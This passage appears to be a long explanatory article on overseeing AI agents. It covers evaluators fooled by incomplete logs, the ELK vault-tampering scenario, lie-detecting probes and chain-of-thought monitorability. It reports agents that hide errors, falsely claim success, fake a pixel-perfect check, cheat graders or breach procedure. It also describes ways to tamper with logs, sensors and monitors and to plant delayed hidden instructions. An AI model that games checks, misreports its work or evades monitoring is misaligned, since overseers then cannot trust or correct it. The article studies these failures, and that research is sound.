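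Sometimes training favours the wrong behaviour however much the evaluator trusts a silent log. In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and should then quietly install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success earns 5 points, a visible failure loses 1, and the installer prints nothing when it succeeds unless the agent asks for a long report that nobody wants to read. Suppose the report loses 1 point and the installation works half the time. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, training favours an agent that skips NumPy. Below 30%, it favours one that prints the long report. The quiet installation never looks best to the evaluator, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

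The problem arises because the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the agent. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, even without a log. Real evaluators lack that knowledge and choose less consistently than the formula assumes. Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model.

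### What remains hidden when the beliefs are known

Suppose the training program knows the evaluator's beliefs $B$ exactly and takes them into account. Unlimited comparisons then reveal $BG$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which agent is best. They don't always reveal $G$. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the value of a whole run. Lang and colleagues prove that a value function $\tilde G$ fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when

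$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\ker B$ contains the changes in value that average to zero for every log, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the changes that rewards for single states can produce. They call the intersection the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases. A value function that gives a huge reward for success with messages off, and correspondingly less for success with them on, fits the data perfectly and would train the agent to hide its errors. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because comparisons of other logs determine the value of stopping after Python, and the value of a silent success then follows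 from the average.

The algebra is the same as for the sensor that reported only the sum of two room temperatures. Adding value to one kind of run and taking it from another leaves every choice unchanged, just as adding a degree to one room and taking it from the other left every reading unchanged. In both cases the possible answers are one solution plus a subspace, and known structure narrows them. The rooms' equations make it possible to work out both temperatures from one thermometer, and the fact that a run's value is a sum of rewards rules out many alternatives that $\ker B$ alone would allow.

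But here the hidden quantity is what the evaluator wants, whereas in the rooms it was part of the environment's state. The rooms' temperature difference also died out by itself, while this ambiguity never shrinks, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. And an agent trained on a wrong guess about $G$ will seek out the runs that the guess overrates.

Near-failures matter here, as they did for the thermometer that measured both rooms almost equally. If the ambiguity is zero, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in $G$, but the bound on those errors grows with the inverse of $B^{\mathsf T}B$ restricted to $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$. This restricted matrix is the counterpart of the observability Gramian.

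In four tests of these examples, the usual training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the beliefs into account found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also caused the failure in the fourth test.

Nobody can write down an evaluator's probabilities for every possible history of a server. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the program works". In a 2017 experiment they cite, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the training program accounted for this mistake, it could count the praise towards grasping and not towards hovering. The ambiguity about what is being praised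 disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about all the observations together span every combination of features that can occur. An approximate model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can. This result is theoretical, and their suggestion of using large AI models to build such a model of the evaluator is still a proposal.

### When the agent can change the evidence

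In Lang and colleagues' model, the agent chooses its actions and the resulting states determine the log. An agent with access to the log could edit it directly. It could also defeat the version check by installing a script that prints the expected number, and the system would no longer be diagnosable.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, made this problem well known with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another searches for actions whose predicted video people like. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, so the video looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe.

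"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes getting the answer from the predictor. If the predictor correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, its internal computations must somehow reflect the tampering. So the paper considers training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those computations. The training data can include only cases in which people are sure of the answer.

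Two reporters would fit such data perfectly. One translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The other reports what a person would conclude from the video. They differ only when the video fools people, and the data contain no such cases. If people mislabel some cases, the second reporter fits better. The training data therefore don't distinguish the two reporters, just as the log doesn't distinguish the two servers. Whether a model's activations can in practice supply the information missing from its outputs is a separate, empirical question.

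Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so a single conceivable counterexample counts against a proposal. They don't argue that the counterexamples are likely.

### More sensors and protected logs

One reply is to install more sensors. The paper agrees that several independent ones are worth having, but objects that a capable enough system might fool them all, and that people would have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own AI.

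In a later post, the Alignment Research Center considered sensors that the AI isn't trained to predict and that only the evaluators see. It worries that the AI might work out that they exist and predict their readings too. A commenter replied that an AI can hardly plan around a sensor if all its training data predate the sensor and contain no hint of it. That seems right for a server whose operators control the data, but it's harder to guarantee that the agent has no hint of the sensor once it can explore the server.

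The post also considers running experiments after the event, but objects that an experiment proposed by an AI could fake the evidence. Exposing thorough tampering might even take longer than faking signs of tampering in an untouched room. A test that looked for short experiments with suspicious results would then rate the thoroughly tampered room as safer than the untouched one.

Researchers have begun to study the problem with data. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets for testing whether a detector can tell real successes from faked ones when several measurements all indicate success. The paper reports a lot of room for improvement in both the detectors and the datasets.

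Another reply is to keep a log that the agent can't write to. The operating system could record every command and its exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Discarding error messages doesn't change that number, so the log would still show the hidden failure. But protecting the log from edits doesn't solve the whole problem, because the agents in Lang and colleagues' examples learn to exploit what a log leaves out without ever editing it.

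### Checking the final state

Evaluators can also check the server instead of the log. Recent tests suggest that this makes a large difference, at least for agents that aren't trying to tamper with anything. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had completed its task. When agents failed, they told the customer that the job was done in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. In telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

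Advani then gave the conversations to language models acting as judges. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing phrases. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on cases with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on new tasks. So the transcripts contained evidence of failure that the judges misread. The classifier might become less accurate if developers trained agents to pass it, since the agents could learn to change their wording.

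Agents also overlook evidence. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots. A fresh judge, given only the final camera images that the agents had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 81% of Codex's. The agents made most of those claims without looking at the scene again. Telling agents which actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a false claim of success only from 87.5% to 81.2%, because a task can fail even when every action succeeds.

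Who carries out the check also matters. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), an agent running on the model Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks at a command line. It wrote a final report in 35 of them, each time stating that it had verified every requirement. In one task, the agent compared the images from its circuit design with those from its own reference model and found a difference. Another agent reached a difference of zero by repairing the design, but this one shifted the comparison to a different frame of the reference, got zero and reported a pixel-perfect result.

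In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that read the exact state of an application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge agreed on 95.

A check of the final state still doesn't show how the agent reached it. The server may have the right version of the program even though the agent switched off a firewall to download it and then switched the firewall back on. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on customer-service tasks that a benchmark had counted as successes because the database ended up correct. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of these tasks involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. Detecting these breaches requires a record of what happened during the task.

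## A language model as a dynamical system: can its state be recovered from its output?

Even a complete record of an installation may not explain why the agent switched off a firewall. To find out, an overseer has to infer the agent's state, and the part of an agent that chooses the next action is usually a language model. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether such a model's state can be inferred from the text it produces. The "feelings" in the title are defined, half-jokingly, as internal states that don't show in the output.

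### The window as the state

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in at most $c$ of them at once. Liu and colleagues define the state as this window of the last $c$ tokens. If $z_t$ is the token at step $t$, then

$$x_t = (z_{t-c+1},\dots,z_t),\qquad y_t=\phi(x_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=\pi(y_t)$$

The network $\phi$ turns the window into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The rule $\pi$ picks a token, such as the one with the highest score. The new token joins the end of the window and the oldest one drops out. The user sees the tokens but not the scores.

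Their theorem says that anyone who has seen the last $c$ tokens knows the whole state. Suppose that $c=3$ and that the model starts from three tokens we can't see, then writes "room", "is" and "free":

| Tokens seen | Window |
|---|---|
| None | ?, ?, ? |
| "room" | ?, ?, room |
| "room", "is" | ?, room, is |
| "room", "is", "free" | room, is, free |

After three tokens, the unseen start has left the window and can't affect anything the model writes from then on. The proof for general $c$ uses the same argument as this table. It holds even if the model picks tokens at random, because we see which ones it picked.

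This makes the model reconstructible but not observable. Many different openings could have led to "room is free", so the starting window remains unknown, like Friday's bookings after the agent had cleared them. Liu and colleagues obtain observability only by assuming that the observer also sees the opening text. Windows are also much longer now. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, has a window of 262,144 tokens, so an observer who missed the start might have to read that many before the theorem guaranteed the full state.

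The theorem also requires the model to pass only tokens from one step to the next. If a model passes lists of numbers instead, its output may reveal nothing about the state it started in. Liu and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that gives the same output at every step, whatever its starting state.

### A prompt the user can't see

In a commercial chatbot, the window usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider that users don't see. It stays in the window however long the conversation gets, so the user can't wait for it to drop out. Liu and colleagues add it to the model as an extra token $s$:

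$$y_t=\phi(s,x_t)$$

In one experiment, researchers tried 100 one-token system prompts on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with ordinary sentences as the user's input. Many of the prompts led to identical text, even after 100 tokens of output. The largest group of prompts with identical output contained 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because both models are old and a single token affects the output much less than a page of instructions does. But a longer system prompt can also contain rules that don't affect the output until a particular subject comes up.

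A user can learn more by choosing the input well. Liu and colleagues designed an input to make GPT-2 reply differently under each of 1,000 system prompts, and the largest group of prompts with identical replies shrank to about 1% of the total. However, they fed this input directly into the model as a list of numbers, which a chatbot's user couldn't do.

They also designed system prompts that take effect only after a delay. When a user asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B began with its usual harmless sentence, then told the user to visit a website. Finding such a prompt took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. A stretch of normal output therefore doesn't show that the hidden instructions are harmless.

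Some services also return the probabilities of possible next tokens, which reveal more than the chosen token alone. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a trained program can often recover a hidden prompt, or something close to it, from the probabilities for one next token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir et al., 2025) used the probabilities from several steps in a row. In one test, this raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%.

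### What the provider can work out

Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and knows every token in the window can recover the model's activations by running the network on those tokens. A user of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so they can't do this even with the complete text.

The user knows even less when the provider hides the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text stays in the context window while they write the answer. To the user, hidden reasoning is like a second system prompt that changes with every reply. A summary helps only partly, because different lines of reasoning can have the same summary.

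The provider has the full transcript and the weights, so it can recover every activation. But it can know the value of each activation without knowing what the activations mean, so it still has to infer the model's beliefs and aims from them.

### From activations back to the prompt

A model's activations can be a complete record of what it has read only if different prompts always produce different activations. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations in transformers, the most common kind of language model.

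The proof uses the distance between the last-token activations that two different prompts produce. This distance is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. For any two prompts, some weights produce different activations, so the distance isn't zero for all weights. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in a set with no volume, and ordinary training steps don't move them into one. Since there are finitely many possible prompts, the probability that any two of them produce the same last-token activations is also zero.

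Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They then wrote a program that recovers a prompt from its activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the program can try candidates for the first token until one gives the right activations, then move on to the second, and so on. On GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The program needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. Recovering a prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they give no efficient method.

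Like the rank tests for the two rooms, the theorem gives a yes or no answer and doesn't show how small the differences can be. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in current models when the activations had full or 8-bit precision, but a few when each number was rounded to 4 bits. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to separate also became harder to separate as prompts got longer.

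Collisions must also exist at ordinary precision. The final activations of Llama-3.1-8B at one position are 4,096 numbers, which can hold 65,536 bits in total at 16 bits each. A token from the model's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible sets of final activations. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so collisions between meaningful texts could still be extremely rare.

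Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a method fails to find information about the prompt in the activations, the information is still there. But if the activations contain the whole prompt, as the theorem implies, they contain every fact stated in it, so finding a fact there doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Models with a running state

A transformer looks back over its window for each new token. Mamba instead compresses everything it has read into a running state $h$ of fixed size. For each token $x_k$, each layer computes

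$$h_k = A_kh_{k-1}+B_kx_k,\qquad y_k=C_kh_k$$

where $x_k$ is now the list of numbers that represents the token. These equations have the same form as those for the two rooms, but in discrete steps and with matrices that change with the input. Kalman's rank tests therefore don't apply directly, and researchers use measurements instead.

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* scores each token by its effect on the layer's output from that point on:

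$$\text{Influence}(k)=\sum_{j\ge k}\lVert C_jA_j\cdots A_{k+1}B_k\rVert$$

In the three models tested, the late layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as the early ones. The abstract reports a strong bias towards recent tokens, but in the results earlier tokens have slightly more influence. The formula favours early tokens because more outputs come after them. It also leaves out how each token changes the matrices.

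Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, tested which parts of the running state matter by removing some of them. They scored each part by multiplying how active it is on ordinary text, a stand-in for controllability, by how strongly it affects the layer's output, a stand-in for observability. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the state raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by only about 1 point from 13.17 in the main test model. Like the Kalman decomposition, this method separates the part of the state that connects inputs to outputs from the rest.

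In both papers, the output is a list of numbers inside the network. Part of the state can strongly affect those numbers even when no one can infer that part from the text.

### Reading a belief from activations

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. It acts as an additional sensor, so an overseer needs to know its error rate and the conditions in which it works. To measure the error rate, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, and such cases are hard to find when the probe is meant to detect what the model believes.

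Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, solved this by choosing beliefs they could calculate. They gave six language models long sequences of letters from simple random machines. Each machine moves between a few hidden states and produces a letter at every step. If $b$ is a row of probabilities for the hidden states, an ideal observer who sees the letter $z$ updates it to

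$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(z)}}{b\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $T^{(z)}$ contains the probabilities of producing $z$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. This is the probability version of the belief state that the agent kept after the payment timed out.

Probes recovered these probabilities from the activations with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the machine and model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When Balcells and colleagues shuffled the correct answers before training the probes, the score was extremely low. For two of the four families of machines, a linear readout recovered the belief more accurately from the activations than from the exact probabilities of the next letter, so the probe was picking up information that the model's next prediction didn't contain.

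Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that the probe reads, to match a different belief. The model's predictions then moved towards those that the new belief implies. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because changing information that the model ignores wouldn't have had this effect.

The probes mostly worked on sequences they weren't trained on, except for some machines in one family. But Balcells and colleagues had selected machines that the models could predict well. The beliefs were also about a random letter generator, so the results don't show that a probe can read what an agent is trying to achieve.

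### Detecting lies

The tokens and weights together determine the activations, so in principle a probe adds no information for a provider who has both. But it can reveal differences between models that the text doesn't show. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. They had trained one to have the goal, so only its denial was false. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, with the models' written reasoning removed.

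Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements the model believes to be false, so they don't have to determine whether it intends to deceive. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model answers differently without pressure to lie, or its training required it to learn the fact. Nearly all of their 163,016 training examples rely on the conversation or on well-known facts, so the hidden goals were a test outside the training conditions. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

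A 3% false alarm rate is high if lies are rare. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of flagged denials would be lies.

They also tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to do a side task. After every tool call, the program added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". An overseer can add this question to a copy of the conversation without affecting the agent's work, whereas cancelling a payment to find out its status changes the payment.

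The probes achieved AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, while the best language models that judged the agents' actions from the text achieved 0.977 and 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text judges saw neither the agents' reasoning nor their system prompts. The agents' activations can reflect their secret instructions, so part of the probes' small advantage may have come from those instructions. Most of the training data is artificial, and only 5.5% of it contains reasoning. An aim that developed by accident in training might look different in the activations from one that researchers put there.

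A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the false statements when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, while the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the same transcripts. The probe therefore couldn't detect anything about Gemini that wasn't in the text.

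### What has the probe learned to measure?

A probe may also measure something other than what its designers intended. In a game from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model reads a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so we can't tell from the training data which one the probe learned to read. Christiano and colleagues' two reporters posed the same problem, because both fitted the same data.

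Jayabahu then tried the probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals. The probe's AUROC in those conversations was 0.006, which means it got the truth almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure need not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth from it. Because the second probe also had about twice as much training data, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the truth from the expected answer. The bit was also in the prompt, so the second probe may have found only a stored copy of it.

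Retraining a probe for each new situation can mislead too. Jayabahu tested one model with 14 versions of its system prompt. A single unchanged probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes retrained for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000, which on their own suggested that the prompt greatly changed how the model represented the truth.

Training the model further can also make a probe unreliable. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though it never rewarded the models for fooling the probes. Jayabahu doesn't claim to explain this result.

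An accurate probe may not add much to what the output already shows. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict when a model would be wrong about the next token. Across 14 models, correcting mainly for the model's output confidence removed an average of 60% of the correlation between the probes' scores and the errors. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a check on confidence alone had missed.

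Some models had almost no signal left after the correction. Carmichael followed two models from the Pythia family through training. The probe worked on both at first but later stopped working on one, even as that model kept getting better at predicting text. A provider therefore has to retest a probe on every new model, and may find that a simple probe no longer detects the signal.

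## Written reasoning as evidence of what an agent is doing

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Overseers can read this text, called the chain of thought, without the access to activations that a probe needs. A command log might show only that an agent switched off a firewall, while the agent's chain of thought might include "the download is blocked, so I'll turn the firewall off for a minute". That line is a direct clue to the agent's aim, provided that it gives the real reason.

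Sometimes an agent's actions alone don't show what it is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, gives the example of an agent that performs badly on a test. The agent may be underperforming on purpose or may be unable to do better, and its actions can look the same in both cases.

Another reason to expect written reasoning to be informative is that most language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation has to pass through the text, much as a person doing long division writes down intermediate results. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. If a task needs a longer chain, the model has to write something down, but it may not write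 down everything an overseer would want to know.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this an opportunity for AI safety, but a fragile one.

### Three tests of monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure how much such text helps. They use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict "a specified property of an agent's actions", as quoted in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). The experimenter chooses the property, such as whether the agent cheated, and a second language model acts as the monitor.

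According to *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a survey, their score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor recognises, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that recognises 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Never flagging anything also scores 0, although it would be highly accurate if cheating were rare.

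In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. They need many runs with and without the hint to tell whether it had any effect. Suppose a model passes 40% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. At least half of its passes with the hint then depend on the hint, though nobody knows which ones. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of passes with the hint that the monitor attributes to the hint by the minimum share that depends on it, and caps the score at 1. A monitor that attributes 40% of them to the hint scores 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A monitor that attributes every pass to the hint scores 1, so this score needs a separate check for false alarms.

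In a process test, the monitor has to identify a step the model took. For example, the model might be given a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. If it gets the right answer, it presumably used one of them, and the monitor has to find that theorem in the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applies six of Guan and colleagues' tests to 12 models, scores process tests by how often the monitor identifies the step.

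In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a property of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program solves the task or only exploits a weakness in the grader.

### Longer reasoning, and reasoning beside actions

Guan and colleagues found that, in nearly all settings, monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than monitors with access only to actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's abilities while being easier to monitor, though this took more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions also improved monitoring. Reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, had not noticeably reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

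OpenAI then ran the tests on GPT-6 Astra, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Averaged over the tests, the two models compared as follows:

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI attributes most of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to how much each model wrote. At the same effort setting, Astra wrote much less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when both models reasoned at length, but it remained in two groups of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In the health questions, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor,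 so it may have found its own style of reasoning easier to read than Astra's.

The scores also need interpretation. In one test, Astra scored higher when judged on its actions alone because it hid a leak of confidential figures less skilfully, not because it was less inclined to hide it. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower partly because the monitor saw workarounds that the model had tried and then undone, and mistook them for cheating.

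### Visible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

Being able to read a model's reasoning does not guarantee that it shows how the model reached its answer or that a monitor can use it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, treat these as separate claims. Reasoning is visible if an observer has access to it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, given the reasoning or the answer, can detect it better than a simple baseline can.

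In one of their experiments, they gave the open model DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions and added a claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. The model chose that option 112 times, including 48 times when it had answered correctly without the claim. They then gave a GPT-5.4 monitor 22 cases, half of them with changed answers. The monitor saw the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, and it classified every case correctly. So did a rule that looked only at the model's answer:

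| | 11 changed cases | 11 unchanged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | The option the "expert" endorsed | The correct option |
| Monitor that also reads the reasoning | 11 right | 11 right |
| Rule: "influenced if the model chose the endorsed option" | 11 right | 11 right |

The monitor's perfect score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning added anything. A fairer test would withhold the final answer from the monitor, as the tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter* do. The score also doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of cases, but a mention doesn't show how the claim affected the model's computation.

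Li and colleagues also found a monitor that failed for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code, and three GPT models voted on whether its analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. They matched the human label in 42% of 59 cases, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it in 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text. All three judges accepted this, but a human expert rejected it because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character.

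There was modest evidence that the stated reasoning mattered to the model. When Li and colleagues removed an activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This doesn't establish that the reasoning was faithful, but the judges' task of comparing an analysis with a reference answer didn't require it to be. A second human expert with the same information agreed with the original labels much more often than the judges did, so the weak point was the judges' competence.

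### What architecture and training change

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in several rounds, passing both tokens and lists of numbers from each round to the next. If nobody can read those numbers, its opaque serial depth can be 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the model it is based on, which writes one token at a time. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma performs just as well when the numbers can represent only tokens with a probability above 3%. Most of these tokens are guesses at the final text. If we count them as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1.

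The two models were similarly monitorable on an adapted version of Guan and colleagues' tests, so an unusual architecture doesn't have to make a model harder to monitor. But Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on the unusual model's design and training, and that more reinforcement learning could make its intermediate states harder to read.

Written reasoning can also be readable but wrong even when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on generated arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems had at most 15 operations. On problems with 23, the model trained on valid solutions got 58% of the answers right. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its right answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct syntax and arithmetic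 but used the wrong quantities. Another model, trained on partly scrambled solutions, was about as accurate but never wrote a valid solution.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues don't measure faithfulness, so the model may have computed the answer properly without writing the computation down. But the result weakens an assumption behind process tests, that a right answer shows the model went through the steps of a valid solution.

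Training can lower monitorability and raise it again. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A judge model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average for a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained the model to increase

$$I(O;Z\mid X)$$

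where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning and $O$ the output. This is the information that the reasoning provides about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. Touchette and Lloyd used the same kind of quantity to limit how much an observation can help a controller. To estimate it, Anwar and colleagues sample several lines of reasoning for one prompt. They compare how probable each output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after all of them. If the reasoning makes no difference to the output, the two are equal and the model earns no reward.

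This training recovered 56.3% of the lost rating and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. The rating measures completeness and readability, though, not whether a monitor predicts anything correctly. A second experiment did test predictions, on a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks without revealing it in its reasoning:

| | Before | After, without a limit | After, with a limit |
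|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on honest solutions | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The limit restricts how far training can change the outputs that follow a given line of reasoning. In the table's averages, the version without the limit has the higher g-mean², about 0.44 compared with 0.36. But only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct, compared with more than three-quarters with the limit, so which version is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The fall in cheating also matters because this training can lead a model to reveal what it is doing or to do something else, as Anwar and colleagues point out.

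Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can fail even when the task requires that reasoning, according to the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

Monitorability is a much weaker kind of observability than Kalman's. The two rooms are observable if their equations pass a test, regardless of who reads the thermometer. Monitorability is a statistical average over test cases, so an overseer can't tell from a high score whether the monitor is right about a particular run. It also concerns a single property, so a monitor that detects cheating in code may not notice what influenced a medical answer.

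The score also depends on the monitor. An earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, separates errors caused by reasoning that lacks the necessary information from errors caused by a monitor that fails to extract it. Only the first kind resembles a lack of observability, because a better monitor can't correct it. Training can add or remove the necessary information, so developers have to measure monitorability again for every new version of a model.

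### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model used a looped transformer, also called recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one passes it through the same group of layers several times before writing anything. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that this saves computing power but adds steps of reasoning that nobody can read.

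Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on models' written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July. Tech Brew reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

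Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

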